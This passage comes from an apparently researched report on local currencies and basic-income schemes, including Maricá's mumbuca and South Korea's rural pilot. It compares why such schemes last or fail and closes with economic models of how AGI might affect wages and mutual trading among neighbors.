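The April 2020 increase was a temporary response to the pandemic. Someone living alone could not get by on 17% of a minimum wage, but Joana's family of four received the equivalent of 70%.

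### Relying on oil

Paying 230 mumbucas a month to 93,000 people costs R$257 million a year. That would be 13% of R$2 billion in oil revenue, or 26% if a fall in the oil price cut the revenue to R$1 billion. The city would then have to divide the smaller revenue among the basic income, schools and clinics. It has also planned to extend the basic income to all residents, which would roughly double the cost.

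The economist Fábio Waltenberg, one of the leaders of the program's evaluation, told Pesquisa FAPESP that the oil revenue should last only about another 15 years. The city could prepare by building up an investment fund, which would need about R$6.4 billion to pay R$257 million a year indefinitely, assuming a 4% return after inflation. Saving that much over 15 years at the same return would take R$321 million a year, more than the basic income itself costs. Residents would then have a claim on what companies produce elsewhere, as Alaskans do through the fund that pays their annual dividend. Without a fund, residents' claim lasts only as long as the oil and the national rules that give Maricá a share of it.

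The program has not yet run under a mayor who opposed it. Washington Quaquá was mayor when the city launched the mumbuca, his successor Fabiano Horta expanded the income, and Quaquá was mayor again by December 2025, according to Meia Hora (2025). A law quoted in a tender file from Prefeitura de Maricá, the city government, protects existing recipients if the residence rule changes. The law would not have prevented the city's December 2021 cut in the payment from 300 to about 170 mumbucas.

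Balakrishnan and colleagues found that recipients thought better of the mayor who had championed the basic income, which gives local politicians a reason to keep it. Lauro Gonzalez, an economist who studies community banks, warned in Pesquisa FAPESP that politicians could capture the project for their own ends.

### Effects on income and work

Between September 2021 and April 2022, researchers from the Jain Family Institute, a New York research organization, and Fluminense Federal University surveyed 2,756 recipients and 2,426 non-recipients. The city had not chosen recipients at random, so Balakrishnan and colleagues matched them with similar people from the register of low-income families. For example, they might compare two 40-year-old mothers with the same schooling and similar earnings before the program, only one of whom received the income. They also gave more weight to non-recipients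 who closely resembled recipients.

The results are in dollars adjusted for Brazil's lower prices. The average household received $180 a month, but its total income was only $104 (9%) higher than that of similar households, mainly because it earned $96 (17%) less from work. The person interviewed worked 7% fewer hours and other household members worked 13% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

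The researchers suggest that some recipients moved to jobs that paid less but suited them better. If so, the income let them turn down the worst jobs. But the matching may have missed differences between people who signed up and people who didn't. About 14,000 of the roughly 20,000 recipient households were already receiving an earlier version of the benefit when the city held an enrollment drive in late 2019, and people with secure jobs may not have bothered to sign up at either stage. Recipients would then have earned less than the comparison group even without the income, and the study would overstate the fall in earnings and understate the gain in total income.

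Household spending was $43 (5%) a month higher, but spending per person did not differ significantly. The basic income raised total household income more in households headed by women and in those with children. It had no significant effect on depression or violence between partners. Children's health and education appeared to improve, but this result did not hold under the researchers' stricter statistical checks. Smaniotto (2025), in *The effect of unconditional cash transfer programs on education*, found that Maricá's schools improved on a national index compared with a weighted group of other municipalities. Oil money could also have improved the schools in other ways, so the basic income may not explain all of the improvement.

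Recipients were less likely to save than the comparison group, whereas previous studies of cash payments had found that saving rose or stayed the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the mumbuca may be the reason. People can't put mumbucas in an interest-bearing account or buy investments with them, so they may not think of them as money to save. Lower saving matters more if the income has to replace wages permanently, because a family without savings has nothing to fall back on when the city cuts the payment.

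### How much money stays in Maricá

Many of Maricá's residents work and can easily shop in Rio or nearby Niterói, so the city pays the basic income in mumbucas to keep their spending in Maricá. Shops were slow to join. The manager of one large supermarket told Freitas and colleagues that it had waited more than two years because the government doesn't always pay on time. After the 2019 expansion, the number of registered businesses rose from about 3,000 to 8,000. One official said shops joined once 20,000 people were asking whether they took mumbucas.

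The Jain Family Institute reports that 46% of the mumbucas issued between 2018 and August 2020 stayed in the local system. This figure may overstate the boost to local trade, because mumbucas also stay in the system when nobody spends them. Freitas and colleagues found that businesses owned by recipients changed 17% of their takings into reais and left 67% in their accounts. Some owners may have been saving, while others may not have known how to use the account or where to spend the money. Other businesses, including the supermarkets, changed 91% of their takings into reais.

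In 2020, businesses owned by recipients made a quarter of all sales in mumbucas and spent 17.7% of that money at other businesses. The rest spent only 5.4% of their mumbucas this way, so the overall share was about 8.5%. At that rate, if Joana's neighbors spend 100 mumbucas at shops, the shops spend about 8.5 at other businesses, which spend less than 1, and total sales come to about 109. The grocer's reais may also stay in Maricá, for instance as an assistant's wages, but the same could happen if Joana paid in reais.

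Maricá's economy has grown. The number of new businesses in commerce rose by about 50% over five years, according to a researcher quoted by Pesquisa FAPESP. The Jain Family Institute's *Policy Implications of the Maricá Basic Income Evaluation* (2025) reports that other studies found formal employment grew more than in similar municipalities. But the city was also spending oil money on much else, including free buses, and its population rose by 55% between 2010 and 2022. Waltenberg thinks other policies contributed to the growth. Maricá might have grown almost as fast if it had paid the same income in reais.

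### Other Brazilian cities

By May 2024, eight cities in the state of Rio de Janeiro had paid benefits in a local currency. Niterói had the largest program after Maricá's, with about 45,000 families. Itaboraí restricted its R$150 benefit to about 2,300 families in extreme poverty. Freitas and colleagues argue that such narrow targeting makes a local currency hard to use, because few shops will install the equipment to accept it for so few customers. Recipients can spend reais regardless of how many other people receive the benefit.

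In Niterói, 7,500 businesses accept the local currency, the arariboia, but much of the money goes to supermarkets. In Courthouse News' *City-backed social currencies spread across Brazil amid legal uncertainty* (2025), one supermarket manager estimated that sales had risen 14% since the store began accepting arariboias, and said it could run out of basic foods on the day the city paid them out. Ana Paula Cunha, who had been unemployed for 13 years, used hers to buy ingredients for cakes that she sold to neighbors, though this income depended on her neighbors having money to spend.

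Waltenberg told Courthouse News that Maricá and Niterói could afford their programs because of oil royalties and the unusual power of Brazilian municipalities. A 2024 law allows the federal government to pay Bolsa Família, its main benefit for poor families, in local currencies. Doing so would spread the currencies to cities without oil, but recipients would gain no new claim and could spend their existing one in fewer places. A bill to set national rules for local currencies was still awaiting approval in November 2026 (Aragon, 2026, *Luta pela moeda social é luta pela soberania do Brasil*).

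### South Korea's youth and rural payments

Lee Jae-myung, now South Korea's president, introduced a youth basic income in 2019 as governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. Residents aged 24 who had lived there for at least three years could claim 250,000 won a quarter, whatever their income. The province and its municipalities shared the cost. Recipients got the money in a local currency they could spend only in their own city or county, mostly in small shops. The payments totaled 1 million won and stopped after a year, so they could help someone start adult life but not replace a wage.

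The national rural pilot pays more and covers all ages. From 2026 to 2027, each eligible resident of the chosen counties receives 150,000 won a month, or about $100. Two of the first ten counties, Sinan and Yeongyang, pay 200,000 won. The basic amount is about 7% of a full-time minimum wage, compared with 17% in Maricá. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Five More Regions Added to Rural Basic Income Pilot Project* (2026), the government budgeted 70.6 billion won to add five areas. It later chose seven. By October, 17 of the 69 counties with officially declining populations were taking part, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026).

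The national government pays 40% of the basic amount, and the province and county pay 30% each. A county with 40,000 recipients needs 72 billion won a year, including 21.6 billion from its own budget. These counties have few companies to tax, so they depend on the rest of the country for most of the money. Lee has proposed making the income permanent and using an existing rural tax to help fund it.

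Residents can spend the money only at registered businesses in designated areas. The rules generally exclude businesses with annual sales above 3 billion won, although some cooperatives and local food stores can take part. Town residents have about three months to spend each payment, while residents of rural townships have up to six because there are fewer shops there. Unspent money then expires, so residents can't save it for old age.

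Some townships have too few shops to absorb even this much spending. The government has therefore let some farm cooperative stores, petrol stations and convenience stores take limited amounts, and let people spend the money at pharmacies and hospitals over a wider area. Traders have also begun to bring traveling markets, pharmacies and hairdressers to villages in response, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *장터가 찾아오고 마을엔 약국·미용실도…월 15만원이 바꾼 농촌의 일상* (2026). Kim's *Rural basic income linked to local jobs, services* (2026) reports that the agriculture ministry is looking for ways to turn the spending into local jobs and services.

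### Sales and newcomers in the Korean counties

Yeoncheon County had paid out 16.4 billion won by April 2026, and residents had spent 13.6 billion of it, or 83%. Sales in the county's townships had risen by 436%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yeoncheon County Sees Rural Basic Income Boost* (2026). The county compared April with the month before payments began, so the fivefold rise probably reflects a low starting point. If the county counted only sales paid in local currency, the figure would have risen steeply even if residents had bought no more than before.

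The number of merchants in the scheme had risen by 13.5% across the first ten counties by June (Kim, 2026, *'Move your address, get $98 a month?'*). Some of the increase may come from existing shops that signed up to get a share of the spending. A better test would be whether the counties have more shops open in 2028, after the pilot ends.

Between September 2025 and June 2026, the population of the ten counties grew by 4.93%, from 318,841 to 334,547, according to *농어촌기본소득 시범지역의 인구 추세 변화와 의의* (2026) by the Korea Rural Economic Institute, a public research body. The population of 33 counties that had applied unsuccessfully fell by 0.33%. The institute does not present this as a causal estimate, but the timing makes other explanations unlikely. Three of the ten counties were chosen later than the others, and newcomers arrived there in large numbers only after that. In December 2025, when the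 government announced their selection, 2,647 adults moved to those three counties, five times the usual number.

People who moved to a county to qualify for payments may leave when the payments stop. Goesan, a county outside the pilot, offered a one-time payment of 500,000 won to anyone registered there by the end of 2025. Its population rose by 2,675 in December, but by June it had lost a third of that gain. In the ten pilot counties, which pay every month and check that recipients live there, departures were 15% below their usual level. The checks, which can include home visits, electricity and water records, and statements from neighbors, have raised privacy concerns.

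About 31% of the extra arrivals came from within 30 kilometers, but the share was 70% in Sinan and 61% in Okcheon, both close to cities. A county next to Sinan that gets no payment may therefore lose residents and customers for its shops. The number of arrivals rose fastest among people aged 65 and over and slowest among people in their thirties. Officials accept that reversing rural decline will take far more than vouchers, according to CNA's *Can monthly vouchers revive South Korea’s shrinking rural communities?* (2026).

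Cash might have attracted just as many people. Fifteen other counties gave their existing residents one-off payments in local currency but excluded newcomers, and their populations fell by 0.54%, much like those of counties that paid nothing. The chance to qualify drew people to the pilot counties, and the government could have given newcomers the same chance with cash payments.

### When local currency differs from cash

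Suppose Mrs. Han, a pensioner, spends 800,000 won a month, with 300,000 going to local shops and the rest to rent, online shopping and trips to a nearby city. If the county gives her 150,000 won in local currency, she can use it for half of her usual local shopping and spend 150,000 won more in the city. The local currency then has the same effect as cash, unless she thinks of it as extra money for local shops.

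Suppose Mrs. Han loses her pension and the county gives her 800,000 won a month, all in local currency. She can buy plenty of food, but she may not be able to pay her landlord or shop online. Local shops might sell far more than if she had received cash, but only because she can't buy what she would have preferred. Waltenberg similarly argues that in Brazilian towns with few suppliers, a local currency limits people's choices, but does less harm when they also have wages or other benefits in reais.

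Barcelona's B-MINCOME pilot paid benefits in both euros and a local currency. From 2017 to 2019, it topped up the incomes of about 950 poor households. During the second year, some of them received up to a quarter of their benefit in RECs, a digital currency that local shops accepted, with each REC worth one euro. A family with a monthly benefit of €1,000 would have received at most 250 RECs, which it could easily spend on food, and at least €750 in euros for rent and other bills. This protected families' choices, but it also meant many could spend their RECs without changing where they shopped.

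Households in the pilot reported less hardship and were more satisfied with their lives, but they were less likely than a comparison group to have someone in work. The pilot varied the conditions attached to the benefit, such as whether recipients had to join a training or community program. It was not designed to compare euros with RECs, so it can't show whether the currency made families or shops better off. Neither Maricá nor South Korea has tested this by paying some people in cash and similar people in local currency.

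The best argument for restricting where people can spend is that they may all want a village shop to survive, but each prefer to buy from a cheaper one elsewhere. If everyone has to spend 150,000 won a month locally, the shop stays open for people who can't drive. But its owner has captive customers and may raise prices. If everything costs 10% more, the 150,000 won buys only what about 136,000 would at ordinary prices, and poor residents pay for a service that the whole village values.

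Freitas and colleagues warn that limiting a currency to small shops could raise prices and lead people to look for ways to exchange it for cash. They would let every business take part and encourage people to use small ones by offering cashback, a partial refund in local currency. With a 5% refund, someone who spends 100 mumbucas at the corner grocer gets 5 back, while a neighbor who needs lower prices can still go to the supermarket. A city could offer the same refund on purchases in ordinary money. In *Seoul's income trial offers dignity, choice*, Park (2026) reports a British professor's view that cash gives low-income households more control over their daily lives.

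## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares thirteen of the main schemes. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Scheme | Years active | Peak participants | Value per participant | Who set values | Backing | Why it declined or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's labour exchange | 1832–1834 | – | – | Valuers | Deposited goods | Mispriced stock, little food, loss of its building |
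| Capitol Hill babysitting cooperative | Late 1950s to at least the 1970s | About 150 couples | – | Fixed: equal hours | Members' willingness to babysit | Recovered by issuing more scrip |
| Neighborhood time banks | Since the 1980s | Median of 105 members in Spain | Median of 6–8 hours a year in Barcelona | Fixed: equal hours | Members' willingness to help | Most need an active coordinator |
| Volunteer Labour Bank, Japan | 1973 to at least 2003 | 4,000 | A few hours a year by 2003 | Fixed: equal hours | Members' willingness to help | Founder died; frail members couldn't earn credits |
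| Nanjing time bank | Since 2014 | 94,000 registered volunteers | About 10 hours saved in total | Fixed: equal hours | Future volunteers and a public fund | City runs it and rewards volunteers early |
| Argentina's barter clubs | From 1995; most closed by 2003 | Perhaps 2.5 million | Over 15% of average income | Buyers and sellers | Members' goods and work | Food shortages, excess and forged notes, a new cash benefit |
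| WIR | Since 1934 | 83,000 | About 21,000 francs of sales a year (2003) | Buyers and sellers | Mortgages and members' debts | Wide range of firms; now shrinking as ordinary loans are cheap |
| Sardex | Since 2010 | – | – | Buyers and sellers | Members' debts | Brokers find trades, and fees pay the brokers |
| Bristol Pound | 2012–2021 | 832 businesses | About £1,200 of sales a year per business | Sellers, in sterling prices | Pounds sterling | Fees didn't cover costs |
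| Sarafu | 2020–2023 | About 41,000 trading accounts | About $4 of payments a month | Buyers and sellers | Donors redeemed some tokens | Operator switched to group vouchers |
| Circles in Berlin | 2021 to the turn of 2024 | – | 720 tokens a month | Buyers and sellers | Donated euros | Donations ran out |
| Maricá's basic income | Since 2013 | 93,000 | 17% of a minimum wage | Sellers, in reais | Public money from oil | Oil revenue continues |
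| South Korea's rural pilot | 2026–2027 | About 335,000 residents in the first ten counties | 7% of a minimum wage | Sellers, in won | Public budgets | Still running |

The values per participant measure different things. A WIR member with sales of 21,000 francs had to supply goods or work in return, and gained only the profit on sales it would not otherwise have made. A recipient in Maricá gets the money outright. The Bristol figure, about £23 a week per business, is spending averaged across 832 businesses. *The Current State of Japanese Community Currency Activities Based on the 2016 Survey* (Izumi and Nakazato, 2017) reports the total as about 5 million Bristol pounds over five years.

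How a scheme set its values did not determine how long it lasted. Buyers and sellers set their own prices in both WIR, which is over 90 years old, and Argentina's clubs, most of which closed within eight years of the first one opening.

### Counting the failures

Researchers tend to study schemes that are large, unusual or long-lived, so counts of every scheme in a country give a better idea of the odds of survival. For *Community Currency in the United States*, Collom (2005) searched the internet and contacted coordinators, and found that only 17 of the 82 local paper currencies Americans had started since 1991 (20.7%) were still active. Because the currencies started at different times, this percentage is not the chance of lasting any particular number of years. It may also be too high, because the count would miss currencies that failed without leaving a trace.

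In Germany, people formed exchange rings, whose members trade services and goods on a shared ledger. Hinz and Wagner (2007), in *Diffusion of a social movement*, put their number at 7 in 1992, about 200 in 2000 and 300 in 2005. Wagner (2007), in *Survival and Growth of New Organizational Forms*, used telephone interviews covering 316 rings to measure survival in two ways. One measure counted only closures as failures, while the stricter one also counted rings in which fewer than 30% of members were active. Wagner concluded that counting closures alone overestimates survival, because many rings still existed but hardly traded. Even the stricter measure probably overestimates it, since successful rings dominated the sample.

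Seyfang and Longhurst (2013), in *Desperately seeking niches*, counted 3,418 local projects in 23 countries. They included a type of currency only where a country had at least five active projects using it, so they left out isolated schemes. Even national networks of currencies lacked reliable, up-to-date information, and the count relies partly on what practitioners told them. According to *In a complementary currency ecosystem*, a text from the Open University of Catalonia, 20 of the 38 national groups in Seyfang and Longhurst's study were growing, 8 were stable and 10 had passed their peak. But a national group can grow while most of its projects fail, if new ones open faster than old ones close.

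The best data on how long schemes survive come from Japan, where Izumi began counting them in 1999. In *Features of Japanese Community Currency Activities during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Izumi and Nakazato (2023) count a scheme as active if it has not announced its end and they can confirm a trade within roughly the past six months. By December 2021, organizers had launched 668 schemes, of which 183 were active. Of the 442 launched between 2001 and 2008, about half closed within four years, 91 (21%) lasted at least ten years, and 50 (11%) were still running at the end of 2021.

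The ten-year survival rate of 21% may leave out some schemes that reached their tenth year and closed before anyone checked, because there were no counts between 2008 and 2016. But it also leaves out trials that lasted less than a year, and the researchers think there were at least 100 of these. If all 100 had started between 2001 and 2008, including them would reduce the rate to about 17%.

Definitions and judgment affect even these figures. Izumi and Nakazato first reported 204 active schemes for December 2016, then revised the number to 227. Kobayashi and colleagues counted over 100 more launches than Izumi and Nakazato. Izumi and Nakazato also exclude new smartphone "currencies" that turn into yen automatically after a single purchase, because the money never circulates. Including them would have raised the number of digital currencies in 2021 from 35 to 62.

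The number of local currencies circulating in France fell slightly, from an estimated 82 at the end of 2019 (Blanc, Fare and Lafuente-Sampietro, 2020, *Les monnaies locales en France*) to 73 at the end of 2022 (their next survey, *Local currencies in France in 2023*). Meyer (2024), in the newspaper article *Comment les monnaies locales réconcilient économie et écologie*, again gave 82 and described rapid growth over twenty years. Either the number had recovered or Meyer used the old estimate.

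### Outside funding

One explanation for these failures is that outside funding ended. Circles in Berlin closed when its donations ran out, and the Bristol Pound needed grants to cover its losses. In Japan, the number of schemes rose in eight prefectures after their governments began supporting local currencies, and many schemes closed when the support ended. But organizers had planned some of them as trials lasting a few years, so they might have closed then anyway. In Shizuoka and Kagawa, the number of schemes stayed flat despite government support, while in Tokyo it grew from 11 in 2002 to 18 in 2007 with hardly any municipal help.

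WIR fits this explanation worst, because it has covered its own costs from interest and fees. Sardex also charges its members. Both fit a broader version, in which a donor, a government or the members must pay the running costs in national money. Some small time banks are exceptions because volunteers run them without pay.

Relying on funders has risks. Seyfang and Longhurst found that aligning a currency with a government policy could attract money, but that the money could move elsewhere when the policy changed. It is unclear how much longer a grant keeps a scheme going, because funders probably choose schemes that already look promising and none of these studies compares similar schemes with and without grants.

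### Backing

Backing a currency with assets protects the people who hold it and might help it last longer, but it doesn't pay the staff. Mortgages back WIR, and reais back the mumbuca. The Bristol Pound closed after nine years, even though sterling backed it and the city council accepted it for local taxes.

Some schemes have lasted without a reserve. Hour Exchange Portland had been running since 1997 on its members' willingness to help each other. September and Kobayashi (2023) describe one model for long-lasting currencies in Japan, a form of mutual credit in which members record their own trades in small passbooks.

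Judging by the totals alone, backing seems to have helped local currencies in Japan. Between December 2006 and December 2021, the number of active currencies that at least some users could exchange for yen rose from 78 to 117, while the number of other active currencies fell from 220 to 66. Many of the new convertible currencies belonged to "wood stations," which buy leftover timber from local forests and pay in money that only local shops accept. Just over 15% of wood stations closed within four years, compared with about half of the schemes launched during the earlier boom.

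But wood stations had a subsidy and a product that outsiders would buy, as well as backing, and it's impossible to tell from the survival figures which of these kept them open. In 2017, many were paying the equivalent of about 6,000 yen a ton for timber they sold to dealers for about 3,000, and local governments helped cover the difference.

### Range of goods

Members have little use for credits that won't buy what they need. Owen's exchange and Argentina's clubs both ran short of food, while WIR's members sell a wide range of things.

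The babysitting cooperative is the clearest exception, since it lasted for years with only one service, which every family both wanted and could provide. Argentina's clubs had far more variety but not enough flour. A scheme therefore seems to need a match between what members want and what they can supply more than it needs a long list of offers. Variety also didn't save the Bristol Pound, whose users could already buy the same things with sterling.

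Wagner found that medium-sized exchange rings were most likely to fail, while smaller and larger ones did better. This does not fit the idea that range matters most, since large schemes usually have more to offer and should then last longest. The odds of failing were also about four times as high for rings that started from scratch as for rings that grew out of an existing one and could draw on its members and experience. Both results are weak, because they are significant only at the 10% level and the model explains little of the difference between rings that failed and rings that lasted.

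Nobody has measured the range of goods in the same way across many schemes. Even if someone did, a wide range could result from a scheme's survival, since sellers prefer to join a currency that other people already use.

### Economic crisis

Crises have helped several schemes start or grow. WIR began during the Depression, Argentina's clubs grew fastest as the economy collapsed, and spending in Sarafu jumped when the pandemic hit Nairobi. Collom found that American cities with local currencies had lower household incomes and more poverty and unemployment than other cities.

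However, the surviving currencies tended to be in places with younger and better-educated people, fewer married couples and more people moving in and out. Wagner found no clear link between regional unemployment and the survival of German rings. Hardship may therefore help explain where people start local currencies, but there is little sign that it keeps them going. Collom compared cities rather than individuals, so the people using the currencies were not necessarily poor.

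Of the schemes in the table, Maricá's fits the crisis explanation worst. Its largest expansion came in 2019, before the pandemic, and depended on growing public wealth from oil. Japan's overall record is also hard to reconcile with the crisis explanation. The number of new schemes fell from 72 in the year to April 2002 to 16 in 2008, when the global financial crisis began, and stayed low during the recession that followed.

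Publicity fits the Japanese figures better. Four national newspapers together published more than 500 articles a year about local currencies in 2002 and 2003, but coverage had fallen sharply by 2007. Hinz and Wagner likewise found that news reports and the example of neighboring districts helped exchange rings spread across Germany. But newspapers write more about local currencies when more people are starting them, so the new currencies may have caused some of the coverage.

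### Who joins and who reports

Studies of members' welfare are less reliable than the counts of schemes. People who join a time bank may already be more sociable than their neighbors, so a survey that finds them less lonely can't show that the time bank helped. Few of the studies had a comparison group, and those that did had other problems. The Hong Kong researchers assigned time credits by district, the Maricá evaluators had to match recipients with similar people after the payments had begun, and the randomized trial in Nairobi reported impossible account balances. We therefore know much more about how much members traded than about whether trading left them better off.

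Surveys of organizers can mislead in a similar way. Organizers of only 53 of France's estimated 73 local currencies answered the 2023 survey, and just 40 of those currencies had taken part in the previous one (Blanc, Fare and Lafuente-Sampietro, 2023, *Restitution de la seconde enquête nationale sur les monnaies locales en France*). If struggling organizers were less likely to reply, the survey makes the currencies look healthier than they are. The average could also change between the two surveys because different organizers answered.

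Promoters wrote much of the remaining evidence. *Monnaies locales, monnaies d'intérêt général*, a study run by the French currency federation Mouvement Sol, describes benefits for citizenship, solidarity, the economy and the environment. It also reports that nearly 40,000 people were using local currencies in France, which would be only about 500 for each of 80 currencies. Blanc, Fare and Lafuente-Sampietro (2025), using their first national survey, doubted that the currencies contributed much to local development. Community Currencies in Action, a European partnership that supported such schemes, acknowledged in *Money with a purpose* (2015) that the field had "only just begun to understand and measure" their impact.

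Accounts and payment records are more reliable than promoters' summaries because outsiders can check them. Sarafu's payment records, for example, showed how many of its tokens were unused.

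## Whether people without market wages could live by trading with each other

Most members of time banks and local currencies have also had a wage, a pension or a benefit, so their experience doesn't show how well people could support each other if employers stopped hiring almost everyone. People lived by exchanging their work long before computers existed, and those without jobs would still know how to bake and nurse and could do so for each other. In theory, this should leave them no worse off than before, but bakers need ovens, flour and somewhere to work, and most people own little equipment and no farmland.

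### The no-AGI zone

The economist Pascual Restrepo makes the most exact version of this argument in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power. He imagines sending a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, to a "no-AGI zone" where they produce things as people did before AGI.

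Say a country's workers earned 1,000 units in total before AGI and now earn only 600. If 1% of them moved to the zone, they could make 10 units there, as they used to. The rest of the economy would lose only 6 units, because a competitive market pays workers what they add to output. Total output would rise by 4, so somebody could profit from setting up the zone. But in a competitive economy, somebody would already have taken any such opportunity. Total wages therefore can't have fallen below 1,000. This holds even if nobody moves to the zone.

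Caselli and Manning (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion about new technology in general in *Robot arithmetic*. Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

Restrepo's proof needs conditions that a real group of neighbors might not meet. It assumes that the group has the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, which a group of unemployed translators wouldn't have. It also assumes constant returns to scale, so that 1% of the workforce can make 1% of everything. But a hundred neighbors, about the size of a typical Spanish time bank, can't run a tiny fraction of an insulin factory. Restrepo also starts from an economy with no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, think it unclear whether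 workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and this condition matters most for people without property. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or minerals are scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them and the proof fails. He expects the harm to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

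That is true of people as a whole but not of a tenant who owns no land. If wages fall from 60 to 30 while income from land rises from 20 to 100, total income rises from 80 to 130, but the tenant's income falls by half.

### What recent models predict for wages

In Restrepo's model, people still earn wages after AGI, but never more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a gardener's work could otherwise produce $15 worth of goods, the gardener can earn at most $15 an hour. In the basic version of the model, this cap stays fixed while computing power and output grow, so labor's share of income falls toward zero even if no worker becomes poorer. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. Ten billion human brains would perform 10^28, using a high estimate of 10^18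 each.

People might still do some kinds of work. Restrepo distinguishes essential work, which the economy can't keep growing without, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance. In his account, computers eventually take on every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but only because their labor is so cheap that replacing them isn't worth the computing power.

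Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* is more hopeful about pay. It argues that people can keep good jobs, however capable AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. For example, if a scarce chip can be used for an hour to either design a drug or plan a wedding, the chip's owner will choose the drug and leave the wedding to a human planner. The limit could be a shortage of chips, or rules restricting how much land and energy data centers may use. Restrepo thinks this protection weakens as computing power grows, because there is eventually enough for both. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs nor pay above any particular level. For example, people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars.

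Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a worse outcome for workers than Restrepo does. They simulate two economies, one in which machines become able to do every task within 20 years and one in which they do so within 5. Wages collapse in both, after about three years in the faster one, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

In the model's starting values, each worker has 4.6 units of capital, such as tools and buildings, and earns a wage of 1.40 units of output. Renting a unit of capital costs about 0.16 at first. Once machines can do everything, a unit of capital can produce 0.50 without any workers, so its owner won't rent it to them for less. The wage falls to 0.50, which is also what a worker could produce with no capital. The workers could still form a separate economy, but without equipment they would earn 64% less than before. If they owned the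 capital, their income from work and capital together would rise from 2.14 units each to 2.80.

Restrepo's workers avoid this loss because his model contains only labor and computing power, so they have no rented equipment to lose when they set up the zone. The forum post *Wages under superintelligence* also concludes that people who can't afford equipment would earn only what they could with their bare hands, even if machines were producing new capital quickly. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that the fall in wages could leave workers without enough to live on.

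Scarce land or minerals make it harder for wages to keep rising. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them, and wages rise forever. When they add a mineral in fixed supply that earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about ten years, and by year 25 labor is no longer scarcer than capital. The mineral limits how much capital is worth building, and without more capital, workers displaced by automation crowd into the remaining tasks.

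But wages can recover. If machines automate research as well, Korinek and Suh find that better technology eventually raises everyone's productivity, including that of workers whose wages had collapsed. They think this will probably happen to some extent, until scarce resources slow it down.

Automation may also stop well short of every task. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, present three scenarios that run only to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the labor share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher. An unemployed translator might then have well-paid electricians for neighbors, who could pay her in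 dollars for any help they wanted. The scenario leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could put the electricians out of work too.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) also treats physical work as the exception, finding that labor can keep a positive share of income if physical tasks remain expensive to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's title, arguing that people will be missed because someone must decide what machines should do, check their work and accept liability for it. These jobs would support the people who held them and perhaps some of their neighbors, but the argument does not show that there would be enough jobs for everyone.

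### A household that needs 100 units

A hypothetical example shows how much neighbors could do for each other. A household's needs cost 100 units a month. Of this, 35 goes to services that neighbors can supply, such as childcare, haircuts and repairs; 40 goes to goods from farms and factories; and 25 goes to rent for the land under its home. The adults then lose their jobs and have no other income.

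| | Services from neighbors | Machine-made goods | Land rent | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When wages stop | 35 | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Goods become ten times cheaper | 35 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Land rent also triples | 35 | 4 | 75 | 79 |

A time bank could cover the 35 units of services if the neighbors have the right mix of skills. This is a generous assumption because services also require materials, and plumbers in Argentina's barter clubs often had no pesos to buy pipes. The household would still need 65 units of ordinary money for food, other goods and rent.

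If machine-made goods become ten times cheaper, the household needs only 29 units instead of 65. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers should hope machines turn out to be far better than people at the jobs they take, partly because that would lower prices. In this example, a part-time job paying 29% of the old wage would be enough to live on. But a household with no income still couldn't pay the 29 units.

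If land rent then triples, the household needs 79 units, more than when its wages first stopped. Cheaper goods saved it 36 units, so rent could have risen to 61, or about 2.4 times its old level, before the increase cancelled that saving. A family that owned its land would need only 4 units however much rents rose.

Rents might rise because machine-run farms and data centers can earn more from an acre than the neighbors can, or because rich owners want bigger gardens. They might also fall, because people without jobs don't need to live near an employer, and machines could make it cheap to build homes and provide services where land costs little. The wage models don't show which effect would be larger.

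The neighbors could also earn money by working for the owners of the land and machines. Suppose there are ninety such households and ten owners. After goods become cheaper, the households need 2,610 units a month between them, so each owner would have to buy 261 units of their services, about seven and a half times what one household uses. The owners could afford this because each would get 225 of those units back as rent from the households. In effect, the households would pay their rent by working for their landlords, and if rent tripled, they would owe three times as much work for the same land.

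Rich people already employ nannies, tutors and personal trainers, so some demand for human services exists. But the owners of the machines could use them for much of this work, and any household they didn't hire would have no way to pay its rent.

### When a machine offers the same service

Suppose machines can provide 20 of the 35 units of services, such as lessons and repairs, at a tenth of the old price. A household with 2 units to spare can buy those services instead of doing 20 units of work for its neighbors in return. If every household does this, trade among neighbors falls from 35 units per household to 15.

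Most families would be better off, because they would get the same services for much less work. People who had only those services to offer would be worse off. For example, a retired teacher might give arithmetic lessons and spend the credits she earns on help with bathing. If a machine teaches arithmetic better and almost for free, nobody asks her for lessons, and she can no longer earn credits for the help she still needs.

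If the families had no money at all, they could not buy even a machine lesson costing a fraction of a unit, so they would go on trading all 35 units of services with each other. Neighbors might therefore trade with each other most when they are poorest. A cash income from outside would improve their lives but could mean they seldom use the time bank.

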